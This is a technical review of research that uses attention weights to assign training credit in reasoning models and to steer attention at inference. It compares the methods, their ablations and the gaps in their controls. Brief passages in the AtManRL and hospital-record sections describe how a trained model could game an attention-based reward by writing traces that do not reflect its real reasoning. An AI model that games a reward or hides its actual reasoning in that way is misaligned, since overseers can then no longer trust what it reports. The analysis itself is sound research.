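Reinforcement learning trains a reasoning model by letting it write several solutions to a problem, checking the final answers automatically and making the better solutions more likely. This training usually gives every token in a solution the same credit. If a correct solution includes a needless second check of the arithmetic, training reinforces the check as much as the calculation that mattered. Judging each step separately normally takes human labels, a second model or many extra samples from each point in the solution. Using attention to judge the steps could take much less extra work, because the model already computes how much weight its final answer puts on each earlier step. This only works if the weight shows which steps the answer used, and the receiver heads that Bogdan and colleagues studied indicated this only roughly.

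### Key-Focus Heads

Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNPO*, used attention to make reasoning shorter. They trained two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger one is the DeepSeek-distill from the diagnosis trial. Both models write a long reasoning trace and then a short solution that restates the steps that led to the answer. The researchers expected some heads to attend from the solution only to those steps in the trace.

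To find such heads, they took 300 math problems that the smaller model solved in at least seven of eight attempts. They avoided harder problems because exploration that looks redundant may be necessary there. For each problem, they chose a correct trace of median length and split it into steps at phrases such as "Wait", "First" and "Therefore". GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled each step as necessary, redundant or uncertain. They kept only the clearer cases, where all three models gave the same label. Before this filtering, agreement corrected for chance was .59 for one model's traces and .64 for the other's.

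The labels describe what a good solution needs, which may differ from what the model used. For example, the annotators' instructions classify a mistaken step that brings no progress as redundant, even if the model relied on it later.

For each head, the researchers calculated:

step score = total attention from the solution to the step / number of tokens in the step

Step Ranking Accuracy = pairs in which the essential step scores higher / all pairs of one essential and one redundant step

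Suppose a trace has two essential steps, A and B, and two redundant ones, C and D.

| Step | Label | Total attention from the solution | Tokens | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | essential | 2.0 | 10 | 0.20 |
| B | essential | 3.0 | 20 | 0.15 |
| C | redundant | 1.0 | 10 | 0.10 |
| D | redundant | 0.9 | 5 | 0.18 |

A scores higher than both redundant steps, C and D, while B scores higher than C but lower than D. The head therefore ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so its accuracy on this trace is 75%. A head that ranked steps at random would average 50%.

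Most heads had an accuracy at or below 50%, but the best reached 95% in the smaller model and 96% in the larger one. Nie and colleagues call the high-accuracy heads Key-Focus Heads. These heads are mainly in the middle and late layers. Averaging several of them improved the ranking only slightly. For training, the researchers used the best three in each model. In DeepSeek-distill, all three are in layer 22, and none is among the four heads trained in the diagnosis trial, which used the same model.

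As with the heads in the diagnosis trial, a head could score well just by finding text that the model is about to repeat, because the solution restates the essential steps and leaves out the redundant ones. Ranking steps by how many of their words reappear in the solution would show how much attention adds beyond word overlap, but the published comparisons do not include such a ranking.

The researchers also tested the effect of removing steps from the model's input. They took traces with correct answers to AIME 2024 problems, which are much harder than the problems used to find the heads, and deleted either the 30% of steps with the highest scores or the 30% with the lowest. The model then wrote a solution from the remaining steps. Deleting high-scoring steps lowered the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was correct, while deleting low-scoring ones made little difference.

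This is better evidence than agreement with labels because it shows that the scores predict how removing text affects results, even on problems unlike those used to choose the heads. But the high-scoring steps probably include ones that state the result, and the researchers did not compare these deletions with random ones. Counting a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeds can also hide a large drop in accuracy. If a deletion cut the success rate of a single attempt from 90% to 45%, at least one of the 32 would still almost certainly succeed.

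### How the scores change the credit

ATTNPO starts from an existing reward with a length penalty. A wrong solution gets 0, and a correct one gets 1 minus a penalty that grows with its length relative to other correct solutions to the same problem. The penalty is at most 0.2 for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger one. The credit for a solution is its reward minus the average reward of the other attempts, so a long correct solution can get negative credit. For example, if its reward is 0.82 and the others average 0.90, its credit is −0.08.

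Normally, every token in that solution would get −0.08. ATTNPO multiplies each step's credit by a factor that depends on the step's attention score. It does this only for correct solutions, because it is hard to tell which steps of a wrong solution were essential.

| Credit for the whole solution | Steps with scores below the threshold | Steps with scores above it |
|---|---|---|
| positive | reduced | unchanged |
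| negative | unchanged | set to zero |

Training therefore reinforces redundant steps less and does not penalize essential ones. A step that gets almost no attention can lose nearly all of its positive credit in the smaller model, while every step keeps at least half in the larger one.

The threshold is the solution's length divided by the length of the whole response, multiplied by the square of the share of correct attempts. For a 200-token solution in a 2,000-token response, it is 0.10 if every attempt was correct and 0.025 if half were. Fewer steps therefore count as redundant on hard problems. Nie and colleagues describe the ratio of lengths as the average attention that a response token gets from the solution. The true average is lower because some of the solution's attention goes to the problem statement and to the attention sink at the start. The threshold is therefore stricter than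 it appears.

The researchers also wanted to cut credit later and more gently on hard problems. Their formula as printed does the opposite. When the success rate is low, cuts can begin earlier and are larger for a step at a given fraction of the threshold. This is probably an error in the printed formula, because removing the adjustment for difficulty made solutions shorter and less accurate, as would be expected if the adjustment had worked as intended.

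### What attention adds to a length penalty

In the main published result, the smaller model gains 7.3 points in accuracy and uses 61% fewer tokens, averaged over six sets of math problems. Most of this comes from the length penalty. The table shows the parts separately, and the first row for each size gives the model before this training.

| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
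|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | none | 54.5% | 8,005 |
| 1.5 billion | length penalty | 62.2% | 4,046 |
| 1.5 billion | length penalty, with less positive credit for redundant steps | 60.5% | 3,167 |
| 1.5 billion | full ATTNPO | 61.8% | 3,114 |
| 7 billion | none | 70.2% | 6,561 |
| 7 billion | length penalty | 73.7% | 4,233 |
| 7 billion | full ATTNPO | 73.1% | 2,922 |

In the smaller model, the length penalty alone accounted for all of the accuracy gain and about four fifths of the token saving. Adding attention reduced length by a further 23% but lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. In the larger model, it reduced length by a further 31% and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. Calculating the scores took almost no extra time, so the saving is useful to anyone who pays for tokens.

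Results were mixed outside mathematics. Compared with the length penalty alone, ATTNPO raised the smaller model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 48.4% to 50.6% and halved the length of its responses. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 39.2% to 36.4%. The larger model was slightly less accurate on both tests and on programming problems.

Nie and colleagues report that doubling the larger model's length penalty to 0.2 made its solutions too short and severely reduced accuracy even without attention, so a better choice of steps may well be part of the method's benefit. However, they did not repeat the training with shuffled attention scores, the equivalent of a random-target control. A simpler comparison would be to cut the credit of every step that begins with a phrase such as "Wait". This rule might have achieved much of the same effect,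 because the method deliberately separates these steps, which often contain redundant checks, and the phrases became much rarer during training.

### Preplan and anchor tokens

In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) used attention to choose which tokens get more credit, aiming to improve accuracy. They included the random comparison that ATTNPO lacks.

They first sorted the heads of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without assistant training, by how far back each head looks on average. The 30% with the shortest distance are the local heads, and the 30% with the longest are the global heads. The researchers averaged the attention weights within each group and defined two measures:

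look-back distance of token t = Σₛ a(t, s) × min(t − s, 10), in local heads

future influence of token s = average of a(t, s) over tokens t from 10 to 100 positions later, in global heads

Here a(t, s) is the weight that token t gives to token s. Distances are capped at 10, so if a token gives 0.7 of its weight to the previous token, 0.2 to the one four positions back and 0.1 to one 50 positions back, its look-back distance is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.5. In a stock phrase such as "by the way", the distance is short after the first word. It rises where a new phrase begins, which is also where the model tends to be less certain about the next word.

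Li, Dong and colleagues call the tokens at these rises preplan tokens, and those with high future influence anchor tokens. They describe a rhythm in which the model looks back at earlier text to begin a phrase, then writes an anchor that later tokens keep attending to. The rhythm is fairly loose, since in 70 school math problems, 53% of the peaks in future influence came at or just after a peak in look-back distance, compared with 37% by chance.

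The researchers tested whether anchors matter by replacing single tokens with other words the model considered likely and letting it continue. Replacing "much" with "long" in "how much Terry spends on yogurt" made the model work out how many days $50 would last, while replacing "over" with "in" before "30 days" left the rest of the text unchanged. When the replaced token had high future influence, the later text shared 53% of its distinct content words with the original, compared with 63% when the token had low influence.

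The difference shows that the measure finds words whose choice affects what follows, but not that attention to those words causes the effect. "Much" specifies what the problem is asking, so changing it would alter the solution whatever the global heads did. Li, Dong and colleagues write that the measure reflects something that "causally governs" the model's planning, which goes beyond what this experiment shows. Elsewhere they say, more carefully, that they don't treat attention maps as unbiased explanations.

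During training, they multiplied the credit of selected tokens by 1.5, whether the credit was positive or negative. They tried selecting preplan tokens, anchor tokens and a combination of the two. In the combination, when the preceding words make an anchor very easy to predict, some of its extra credit moves to the preplan token before it. The table gives accuracy in percent for the combination and for three comparisons: equal credit, extra credit for random tokens, and extra credit for tokens the model was uncertain about.

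| Task | Model | Equal credit | Random tokens | Uncertain tokens | Tokens chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle | Qwen3-4B | 52.6 | 55.0 | 57.7 | 63.1 |
| ZebraLogic, logic puzzles | Qwen3-4B | 83.9 | 89.3 | 90.3 | 93.5 |
| questions from many fields | Qwen3-4B | 48.0 | 47.8 | 48.0 | 50.1 |
| five math tests | Qwen3-4B | 37.1 | 37.1 | 37.2 | 39.2 |
| five math tests | Qwen3-8B | 39.4 | 39.6 | 40.1 | 43.2 |

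On ZebraLogic, extra credit for random tokens produced 5.4 of the 9.6 points gained. On the math tests, it made almost no difference, so the choice of tokens accounts for nearly all of the smaller gains there. When the extra credit went to the lowest-scoring 40% of tokens instead of the highest-scoring, Qwen3-8B's math average fell to 32.5%, well below its average with equal credit. Choosing tokens by gradients gave an average of 40.0%. These comparisons are good evidence that the attention measures help identify which tokens to credit.

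But the gains depend heavily on which attention weights go into the measures. The researchers took them from five layers in the middle third of the model. Qwen3-4B's math average fell to 35.1% when they used layers from the whole model, and to 36.5% when they used all heads instead of the local and global groups. Both scores are worse than with equal credit. The main results use the settings that scored best in each comparison, and those comparisons used the same tests as the main results, so tuning probably accounts for part of the gain.

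### Disabling heads to weight training steps

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, scored reasoning steps by the effect of disabling certain attention heads. They used ordinary fine-tuning on written solutions, with no reinforcement learning. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they used the retrieval score to find the 5% of heads that copy most. They then made each of these heads spread its attention evenly over the text and measured how much worse the model predicted each token of a training solution.

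step score = average increase in prediction loss over the step's tokens

The 20% of steps with the highest scores get twice the weight of the others during fine-tuning. A final adjustment keeps the average weight at 1, so if the selected steps contain 20% of the tokens, they get a weight of 1.67 and the other steps get 0.83.

The researchers fine-tuned a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 1,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Average accuracy on four tests was 65.4% with equal weights during training and 70.3% with attention-based weights. That average counts each test equally, even though the two AIME tests are smaller than the others. Across all 758 questions, the model answered about 20 more correctly.

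| Steps with double weight | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (198 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 56.7% | 94.4% | 60.6% |
| random 20% | 56.7% | 94.0% | 61.6% |
| most uncertain 20% | 63.3% | 93.8% | 64.1% |
| 20% chosen by AIR | 66.7% | 95.6% | 65.7% |

Choosing random steps had almost no effect, so the choice of steps seems to matter. AIR's advantage over choosing uncertain steps is 13 questions out of 728, including one AIME problem, and each result comes from one run. This is too little evidence to show that attention heads identify better steps than uncertainty does.

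The score improves on reading attention weights because it measures the effect of changing what the heads do. But a high score doesn't always mean that a step is important. Disabling copying heads makes copied text harder to predict, so a step can score highly because it repeats numbers from earlier in the solution. The published comparisons also don't include disabling the same number of random heads, which would show whether any damage to the model gives similar steps high scores.

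Liu, Wu and colleagues also used the loss increase to choose whole problems from a pool of 59,000. With solutions by DeepSeek-R1, 1,000 problems selected this way produced an average accuracy of 67.1%, compared with 65.4% for a set other researchers had selected partly by hand. With solutions by a Gemini model, the partly hand-picked set did better, at 56.5% against 54.8%. Both selections clearly beat randomly chosen problems, and automatic selection takes much less work.

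### A mask over the reasoning trace

The methods described so far set how strongly training reinforces particular steps or tokens. In *AtManRL*, Höth, Kersting and colleagues (2026) made the reasoning trace's influence on the answer part of the reward itself, aiming to stop models from writing reasoning that doesn't affect their answers.

After the model writes a trace and an answer, the method adds a negative number to the query-key product of every token in the trace. This is a softer form of the blocking that researchers use to test heads. With the published settings the number is −4, which multiplies each trace token's share of attention by about 0.018 before the softmax rescales the weights. A head that gave the trace 0.40 of its attention would then give it about 0.01. The prompt and the answer remain fully visible.

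The method then adjusts these numbers in 200 small steps to make the original answer likely again. They can rise to at most zero, which restores normal attention. The model's own parameters stay fixed. If the answer depends on "15 + 30 = 45", the adjustment should restore attention to those tokens. It can leave "Okay, let me think about this" suppressed, because restoring attention to that phrase would not make the answer more likely.

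The reward for a trace is meant to be the average amount of attention that the method had to restore. But the printed formula is reversed, giving 1 to a token that stays suppressed and 0 to one that returns to normal. This is probably another mistake, since the results fit the verbal description better. A second reward depends on whether the answer is correct.

Höth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on this combined reward and compared it with the same model rewarded only for correct answers. Accuracy here is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts.

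| Test | Reward | Average tokens in the trace | Accuracy | Numbers | Common function words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | correct answers | 187 | 90.0% | 11.4% | 28.8% |
| GSM8K | with the mask reward | 104 | 89.6% | 16.8% | 21.6% |
| MMLU | correct answers | 240 | 78.5% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| MMLU | with the mask reward | 130 | 78.6% | 2.9% | 37.5% |

Traces became almost half as long without a meaningful change in accuracy. On the math problems, they also contained relatively more numbers and symbols. A reward based on an average should have this effect, since filler words lower the average. The experiment did not compare this reward with an ordinary length penalty. ATTNPO's results show that such a penalty can also halve the length of a model's reasoning without lowering accuracy, so the shorter traces do not yet show that the mask helps.

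AtManRL's measurement is closer to a causal test than reading attention weights is, because it scores a token by how attention to that token affects the answer. An attention sink would look important from its weights, but suppressing it would barely change the answer's probability, so there would be no reason to restore it.

If two steps contain the same result, restoring attention to either one may be enough, and the other will look unimportant even if the model normally uses both. The model may also have copied only its stated conclusion, as in the patching experiments on reasoning traces. Höth and colleagues acknowledge that influence on the answer is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful trace, and they have not yet tested whether training made traces more faithful. They also warn that the reward may discourage phrases such as "Wait, let me rethink", which can mark the point where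 a model corrects a mistake.

### An attention reward without the model's attention

The name of a reward can be misleading. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Better EHR Reasoning in LLMs*, trained language models to predict deaths and readmissions from hospital records, using an "attention alignment" reward. The language model writes a list of the features it considers important. The reward compares that list with the features that ConCare, a small neural network built for hospital records, highlights through its own attention:

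reward = features on both lists / features on either list

If the language model names four features, ConCare highlights five and three appear on both lists, the reward is 3/6, or 0.5. Fang and colleagues did not use the language model's attention weights because extracting them during training would be slow and the two networks have very different designs. The "expert" in their description is ConCare, not a doctor.

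The reward may still improve predictions. When the researchers removed it, their main measure of prediction quality fell from 83.0 to 76.6 on one set of hospital records and from 24.0 to 20.3 on another, although the second difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. But the reward trains what the model writes about its reasons. A model could learn to list the features that ConCare weights heavily and base its prediction on others, so a higher score isn't evidence about what its heads do or whether the list is faithful.

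### Whether training changes what attention measures

In the diagnosis trial, the loss directly rewarded weight on the marked findings, which made the focus score circular. ATTNPO and the preplan-and-anchor method put less pressure on attention because they use it only to set the size of the credit. Nothing in their objectives directly pushes the heads to attend more to particular steps. Both methods also check final answers independently of attention, so changes in attention weights cannot by themselves raise measured accuracy.

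Training could still change what the scores measure. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters that produce the attention weights, and it favors steps that score well. A model might learn to phrase steps in words that its solution will repeat. Copying heads would then attend to those steps more, whether or not the answer depended on them.

Nie and colleagues checked whether their heads were stable by recalculating every head's Step Ranking Accuracy during training. The correlation with the original values was 0.92 after 500 steps and 0.88 after 1,000 in the smaller model, and 0.93 and 0.89 in the larger one. But they trained these models with the length penalty alone, so the check shows that the heads stay stable during ordinary reinforcement learning for shorter answers, not whether they do when their own scores determine the credit.

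The correlation also covers hundreds of heads, most of which never distinguished essential steps from redundant ones, so it could stay high even if the three heads that ATTNPO uses became much less accurate. A more informative check would measure those three heads after full ATTNPO training, on newly written traces, and repeat the deletion test. If deleting high-scoring steps still did more damage than deleting low-scoring ones, the scores would still at least partly indicate which steps are essential.

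AIR avoids this problem because a separate, unchanged model scores all the steps before training begins. AtManRL fits a new mask to every trace, so its measurement keeps up with changes in the model. However, it rewards the model directly for a high score, which creates the strongest incentive to exploit the measure. If the model could solve a problem without writing out the steps, it could score well on both rewards with a very short trace that contained little more than the answer. The trace would then reveal almost nothing about how the model solved the problem.

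## Changing attention while the model runs

Attention supervision and attention-based rewards both change a model's parameters, so a gain in accuracy may come from the extra training rather than the change in attention. Steering a trained model keeps its parameters fixed and only shifts attention toward a chosen span, so any change in the answer must come from that shift. COMPASS also kept the parameters fixed, but it added to the heads' outputs instead of shifting their attention.

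In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues edited queries and keys to move attention from the sink to the relevant part of a text, and the model's score rose from 59.4 to 64.5. Shifting attention the other way lowered the score to 47.2. *Tinted Frames* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that answer questions about images. The wording of a question can draw attention away from the relevant part of the picture, and accuracy recovered steadily as the researchers restored that attention.

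Such results show that attention can affect the answer, but not that attention explains the answers a model gives without steering. If steering a head toward a lipase result changes a diagnosis, the unsteered model may still have reached its usual diagnosis by another route, while that head attended to the start marker and contributed little. Most steering methods also use labelled examples to choose heads or set the steering strength, so they are still partly fitted to the task even without training.

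### Rescaling the weights of chosen heads

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced an early and influential method called PASTA. A user marks part of the prompt. In selected heads, PASTA shrinks the weight of every unmarked token by a factor α and rescales the results to add up to 1:

new weight of a marked token = a / C

new weight of an unmarked token = αa / C

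C = total weight on marked tokens + α × total weight on unmarked tokens

The original weight is a, and α is 0.01 in the experiments. For example, if a user marks "lipase" and "high" in a made-up text of four tokens, C is 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80, or 0.208.

| Token | Marked | Original weight | After shrinking | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | no | 0.70 | 0.007 | 0.034 |
| "lipase" | yes | 0.15 | 0.150 | 0.721 |
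| "high" | yes | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.240 |
| "today" | no | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The marked words' share of the attention weight rises from 0.20 to 0.96, and "lipase" still gets three times as much as "high". Adding 4.6 to the scaled query-key product of each marked token before the softmax would have the same effect. A head that gave the two words only 0.001 of its weight before steering would give them about 0.09 afterward, so PASTA works mainly on heads that already attend to the span a little.

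The researchers chose heads by steering each one alone on 1,000 training examples from each of several tasks and keeping those that ranked high on every task. This selects heads by their effect on the answer, unlike the head score in the diagnosis trial. In LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, the method worked best with 50 to 100 heads.

In two of the four test tasks, the model had to follow a marked instruction, such as replacing "she" and "he" with "they", and in the other two it had to use a marked fact. LLaMA-7B averaged 67.3% without steering, 73.5% with three worked examples in the prompt, and 95.5% with PASTA. When the researchers selected the heads without using the test task, PASTA still averaged 85.9%.

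In the CounterFact task, the prompt gives an old fact and a new one, such as that Kevin Garnett was previously a basketball player but is currently a baseball player. With the new fact marked, LLaMA-7B favored it 99.6% of the time, up from 58.5%. Because the mark practically identifies the answer, this result shows strong control over which statement the model follows but does not show that it reasons better.

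### Editing keys before attention

PASTA needs the full table of attention weights. FlashAttention, a widely used way of computing attention, saves time and memory by never storing that table, so the two are incompatible. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, solved this with SEKA, which edits the key vectors of marked tokens before the model computes any attention:

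k′ = k + (g⁺P⁺k + g⁻P⁻k) / 2

Each matrix P keeps only the part of a key that lies along certain directions, and the factors g set the strength of the edit. To learn the directions, the researchers paired short texts with a relevant question, an irrelevant question or no question, and recorded the keys at the answer. P⁺ keeps the directions most strongly associated with relevance, while P⁻ comes from the irrelevant questions and keeps the directions least associated with them. SEKA edits only heads whose keys differ enough between relevant and irrelevant questions.

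Suppose there is a single matrix, P, which keeps only the first coordinate of a key. If a marked token's key is (2, 1) and g is 0.5, the key becomes (3, 1). Its product with the query (1, 1) rises from 3 to 4, so the token gains attention. Its product with the query (−1, 1) falls from −1 to −2, so the token loses attention. PASTA instead favors marked tokens by the same factor for every query.

Li, Niu and colleagues also tried random directions, first in the selected heads and then in all heads. The table shows scores in percent.

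| Model | Task | No steering | PASTA | SEKA | Random directions, selected heads | Random directions, all heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | CounterFact | 45.0 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 95.0 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | occupation from a biography | 79.8 | 89.6 | 91.0 | 86.6 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | changing pronouns | 93.1 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 90.4 | 42.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | CounterFact | 45.3 | 68.3 | 98.9 | 63.1 | 61.0 |
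| Gemma 3 12B | occupation from a biography | 91.3 | 94.7 | 93.0 | 91.8 | 90.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | changing pronouns | 93.9 | 68.5 | 97.7 | 47.3 | 55.6 |

In Qwen3 4B, random directions produced 50 of the 54 points gained on CounterFact. A random projection still enlarges the existing query-key product on average, which helps explain this result. In Gemma 3 12B, however, the learned directions were essential. The random-direction control changes how SEKA edits the marked tokens, but not which tokens it edits. The main comparisons do not include a control that marks a random span, which would be closer to the random-target controls used in training.

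Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to value vectors in *PRISM-Δ*, so that it changes what a marked token passes on as well as how much weight the token gets. Adding value edits to their key edits raised Gemma 3 4B's pronoun score from 89.1% to 90.2%, but lowered Gemma 3 12B's CounterFact score from 98.9% to 93.4%. Results that include value edits don't isolate the effect of attention weight.

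### Comparing outputs with and without the span

Tian and Zhang (2024), in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, took a route that leaves the heads alone. Their method, SPA, runs the model twice at each step, once on the full text and once with the marked span masked out, and combines the scores for each possible next token:

new score = ω × score with the span + (1 − ω) × score without it

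An ω of 1 gives the ordinary output, and 1.25 worked well across the models tested. Suppose two candidate tokens both score 3 with the span present, but without it the first scores 2 and the second scores 4. With ω = 1.25, the first gets 1.25 × 3 − 0.25 × 2, or 3.25, and the second gets 2.75. SPA therefore favors the token that the marked text supports.

Tian and Zhang describe SPA as simulating attention steering, but it does not deliberately change any attention weights. A better answer under SPA shows that the marked text matters, but it is not evidence about any attention head.

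On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, SPA raised the score of the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder from 75.6% to 88.5%, above the unsteered 33-billion-parameter version's 81.7%. These results overstate the benefit of steering because SPA was applied only when the first program failed its tests, so the steered model got a second try and steering could not break a program that already worked. When SPA ran without test results, the average gain on HumanEval was 4.7 points.

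### Moving the emphasis as a solution develops

Emphasizing a fixed span works for an instruction, but the text that matters in a long solution changes from step to step. ATAR, which Zhang, Tian and Zhang (2025) describe in *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models*, has the model alternate between writing a short plan step and carrying it out. ATAR emphasizes the original question while the model writes a plan step, and both the question and that step while the model carries it out, without anyone having to mark the text by hand.

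The strength depends on how confident the model is:

strength = base strength × average of 1/p over the tokens in the step

Here p is the probability the model gave each token. For probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the average of 1/p is 1.85, so one low-probability token nearly doubles the push. A cap stops very small probabilities from making the push extreme.

The important ablation keeps the plans but removes the steering. A second ablation steers only toward the question, at a fixed strength. The average includes AQuA, which is a math test, along with two tests of common sense and a mixed set of hard reasoning tasks.

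| Model | Method | GSM8K | AQuA | MATH-500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | ordinary step-by-step prompt | 77.0 | 50.8 | 43.4 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | plans, no steering | 79.0 | 53.2 | 47.6 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | plans, fixed steering | 80.1 | 48.0 | 48.8 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | full ATAR | 83.9 | 55.5 | 50.2 | 60.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | ordinary step-by-step prompt | 84.5 | 61.8 | 61.2 | 62.4 |
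| Phi-4-mini | plans, no steering | 78.8 | 58.7 | 55.4 | 59.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | plans, fixed steering | 84.3 | 62.6 | 57.2 | 63.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | full ATAR | 88.0 | 68.5 | 62.6 | 66.6 |

In Llama, the plans and the steering each account for about half of the gain over an ordinary prompt. Phi-4-mini did worse with the plans alone than with an ordinary prompt. Adding steering raised its score by 7.0 points, which put it only 4.2 points above its score with an ordinary prompt.

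These experiments used SPA to apply the emphasis, so they show that repeatedly emphasizing the right text helps, but not that changing attention weights does. The researchers also ran ATAR with PASTA on an older Llama model, and accuracy rose from 24.2% to 26.5% on AQuA and by 2 to 3 points on two other tests. That comparison didn't include plans without steering, so the plans may explain part of the gain.

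### Tying rule labels to rules

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention*, changed attention weights directly. Their prompts label each rule in a logic problem with a number, such as "Rule14" for "If something is round then it is red". Worked examples show the model how to cite rules by number. The label and the rule may be far apart, so the researchers strengthened the link between them.

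They chose heads by the shape of their attention. A weight counts as strong if it exceeds 0.04, and each head gets a score:

diagonal score = strong weights whose diagonal neighbor is also strong / all strong weights

The diagonal neighbor of the weight from position i to position j is the one from i + 1 to j + 1. A head that copies a phrase word by word produces such diagonals. So does a head in which each token attends to itself, although it carries nothing from one token to another. Heads scoring above 0.3, between 7% and 20% of the total, received the intervention. Before the softmax, it changes two kinds of query-key product:

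from a label to its own rule: add c × median + b

from a label to any other rule: subtract infinity, which blocks attention

The median is over the head's own products, and the defaults are c = 1 and b = 0. As printed, the first line would weaken the link in any head with a negative median.

The researchers changed attention only while the model read the prompt, before it had cited any rule in the new problem. A label also cannot attend to the rule text that follows it. The strengthened links therefore seem to act mainly on the worked examples. Accuracy is given in percent, before and after the intervention.

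| Dataset | Problems | Qwen3 32B | OLMo 2 32B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 600 | 79.7 → 82.5 | 65.0 → 67.5 | 76.3 → 76.3 |
| ProntoQA | 500 | 99.2 → 99.4 | 92.6 → 93.0 | 99.4 → 99.0 |
| Logical Deduction | 300 | 88.0 → 89.7 | 51.3 → 54.3 | 91.7 → 92.3 |
| FOLIO | 204 | 69.6 → 71.1 | 64.2 → 64.2 | 70.6 → 72.1 |

The largest gain here was 17 problems out of 600. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the tests with a more compact prompt and added GSM8K, where the gain was at most 6 problems out of 1,319. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 27 comparisons and fell in two, so the intervention probably helps a little.

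### Where steering helps and where it hurts

Long inputs gain the most from steering. With SPA switched on for every HumanEval task, the average gain was 1.1 points for the shortest third of prompts, 3.2 for the middle third and 11.7 for the longest. The longest prompts were also the hardest, with only 30.8% solved before steering, so length may not be the whole reason. ATAR did slightly worse than an ordinary prompt on solutions of five steps or fewer.

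Li, Niu and colleagues hid an answer in one of 30 passages. Models tend to miss the answer when it is near the middle. Steering toward the middle passages with SEKA removed that weakness. Steering toward all 30 helped mostly when the answer was near either end, and sometimes made results worse when it was in the middle. With PASTA, the model generally scored lower than it did unsteered, whichever passages it was steered toward.

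SEKA's clearest improvement on neglected instructions was with Gemma 3 4B, whose pronoun score rose from 41.3% to 81.5%. But the instruction always came at the end of the prompt, so the test does not measure the effect when an instruction is in the middle of other text.

Marking the wrong span can substantially lower accuracy. When ATAR emphasized only the current plan step, not the question, Llama's accuracy on AQuA fell to 40.9%, almost ten points below its accuracy with an ordinary prompt. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff* (2026) covers other ways of steering models toward the text they are given, all of which significantly lowered accuracy when that text was a distractor. None of these experiments marked a misleading finding in a patient record, so the size of the risk in diagnosis is unknown.

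SPA helped less when Tian and Zhang used it to emphasize only the words that programmers had picked out as important in each task. The gain on HumanEval was 3.7 points, compared with 5.5 for emphasizing the whole description and 4.8 for the entire prompt. They suggest that a model needs different words at different steps, and that punctuation and other unremarkable tokens also matter. This result raises doubts about attention supervision, which relies on the same kind of annotation.

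Steering too strongly makes a model follow the marked text at the expense of everything else. When Zhang, Singh and colleagues marked an instruction to give a person's occupation in JSON, a data format, the share of GPT-J's outputs that were valid JSON rose from 28.8% to 91.5%, but the share with the right occupation fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. They advise against setting α to zero, because the steered heads then lose the rest of the prompt completely. SPA's gains peak at a moderate ω and then decline. Nguyen and colleagues found that adding a large constant to every label's link could reduce accuracy on ProofWriter.

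One remedy is to steer only as much as necessary. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) describes a method that acts only when attention to the marked span is below a target share, such as 0.1. In a single example with an extreme target, the model's output became incoherent.

The evidence on whether steering every head helps is mixed. Steering every head with PASTA lowered LLaMA-7B's score on the JSON task, much as supervising every head hurt the diagnosis models. But *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that multiplying attention to the instruction in all heads matched or beat other steering methods on 15 tasks. Nguyen and colleagues also saw gains in both 32-billion-parameter models from intervening in every head. The strength and type of change probably matter as much as the number of heads.

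Increasing attention to the right words also doesn't always improve the answer. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) put the answer-relevant words of a text in capitals or alternating case. Attention to those words rose in every model without a reasoning phase, but accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Changing the case also changes the tokens, so some of the drops in accuracy may come from the text being harder to read.

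### Cost and permanence

Li, Niu and colleagues measured the overhead of steering Qwen3 8B on inputs averaging 4,362 tokens. AdaSEKA is a version of SEKA that combines several sets of directions to suit each query.

| Method | Seconds per input | Peak memory, ten inputs at once |
|---|---|---|
| no steering | 0.55 | 27.6 GB |
| SEKA | 0.58 | 27.7 GB |
| AdaSEKA | 0.82 | 43.2 GB |
| PASTA | 1.58 | 50.8 GB |
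| SPA | 5.87 | one input at a time only |

Zhang (2023) said in the code release for *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* that PASTA does not increase inference time, but PASTA nearly tripled it here because it could not use FlashAttention. SPA seems to add much less time. In Tian and Zhang's own test, it took 9.8 seconds per task, compared with 7.7 without steering, but that test used programming tasks and applied steering only after a failure.

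Setting up steering also takes computation. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, so testing each one on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks takes about four million runs. PRISM-Δ needs only 100 synthetic pairs of questions to learn its directions. A LoRA update can be merged into the model's matrices, so it adds no time per answer. However, the published results don't include training time for a model fine-tuned on the same tasks, so it isn't known at what point fine-tuning would take less computation than steering.
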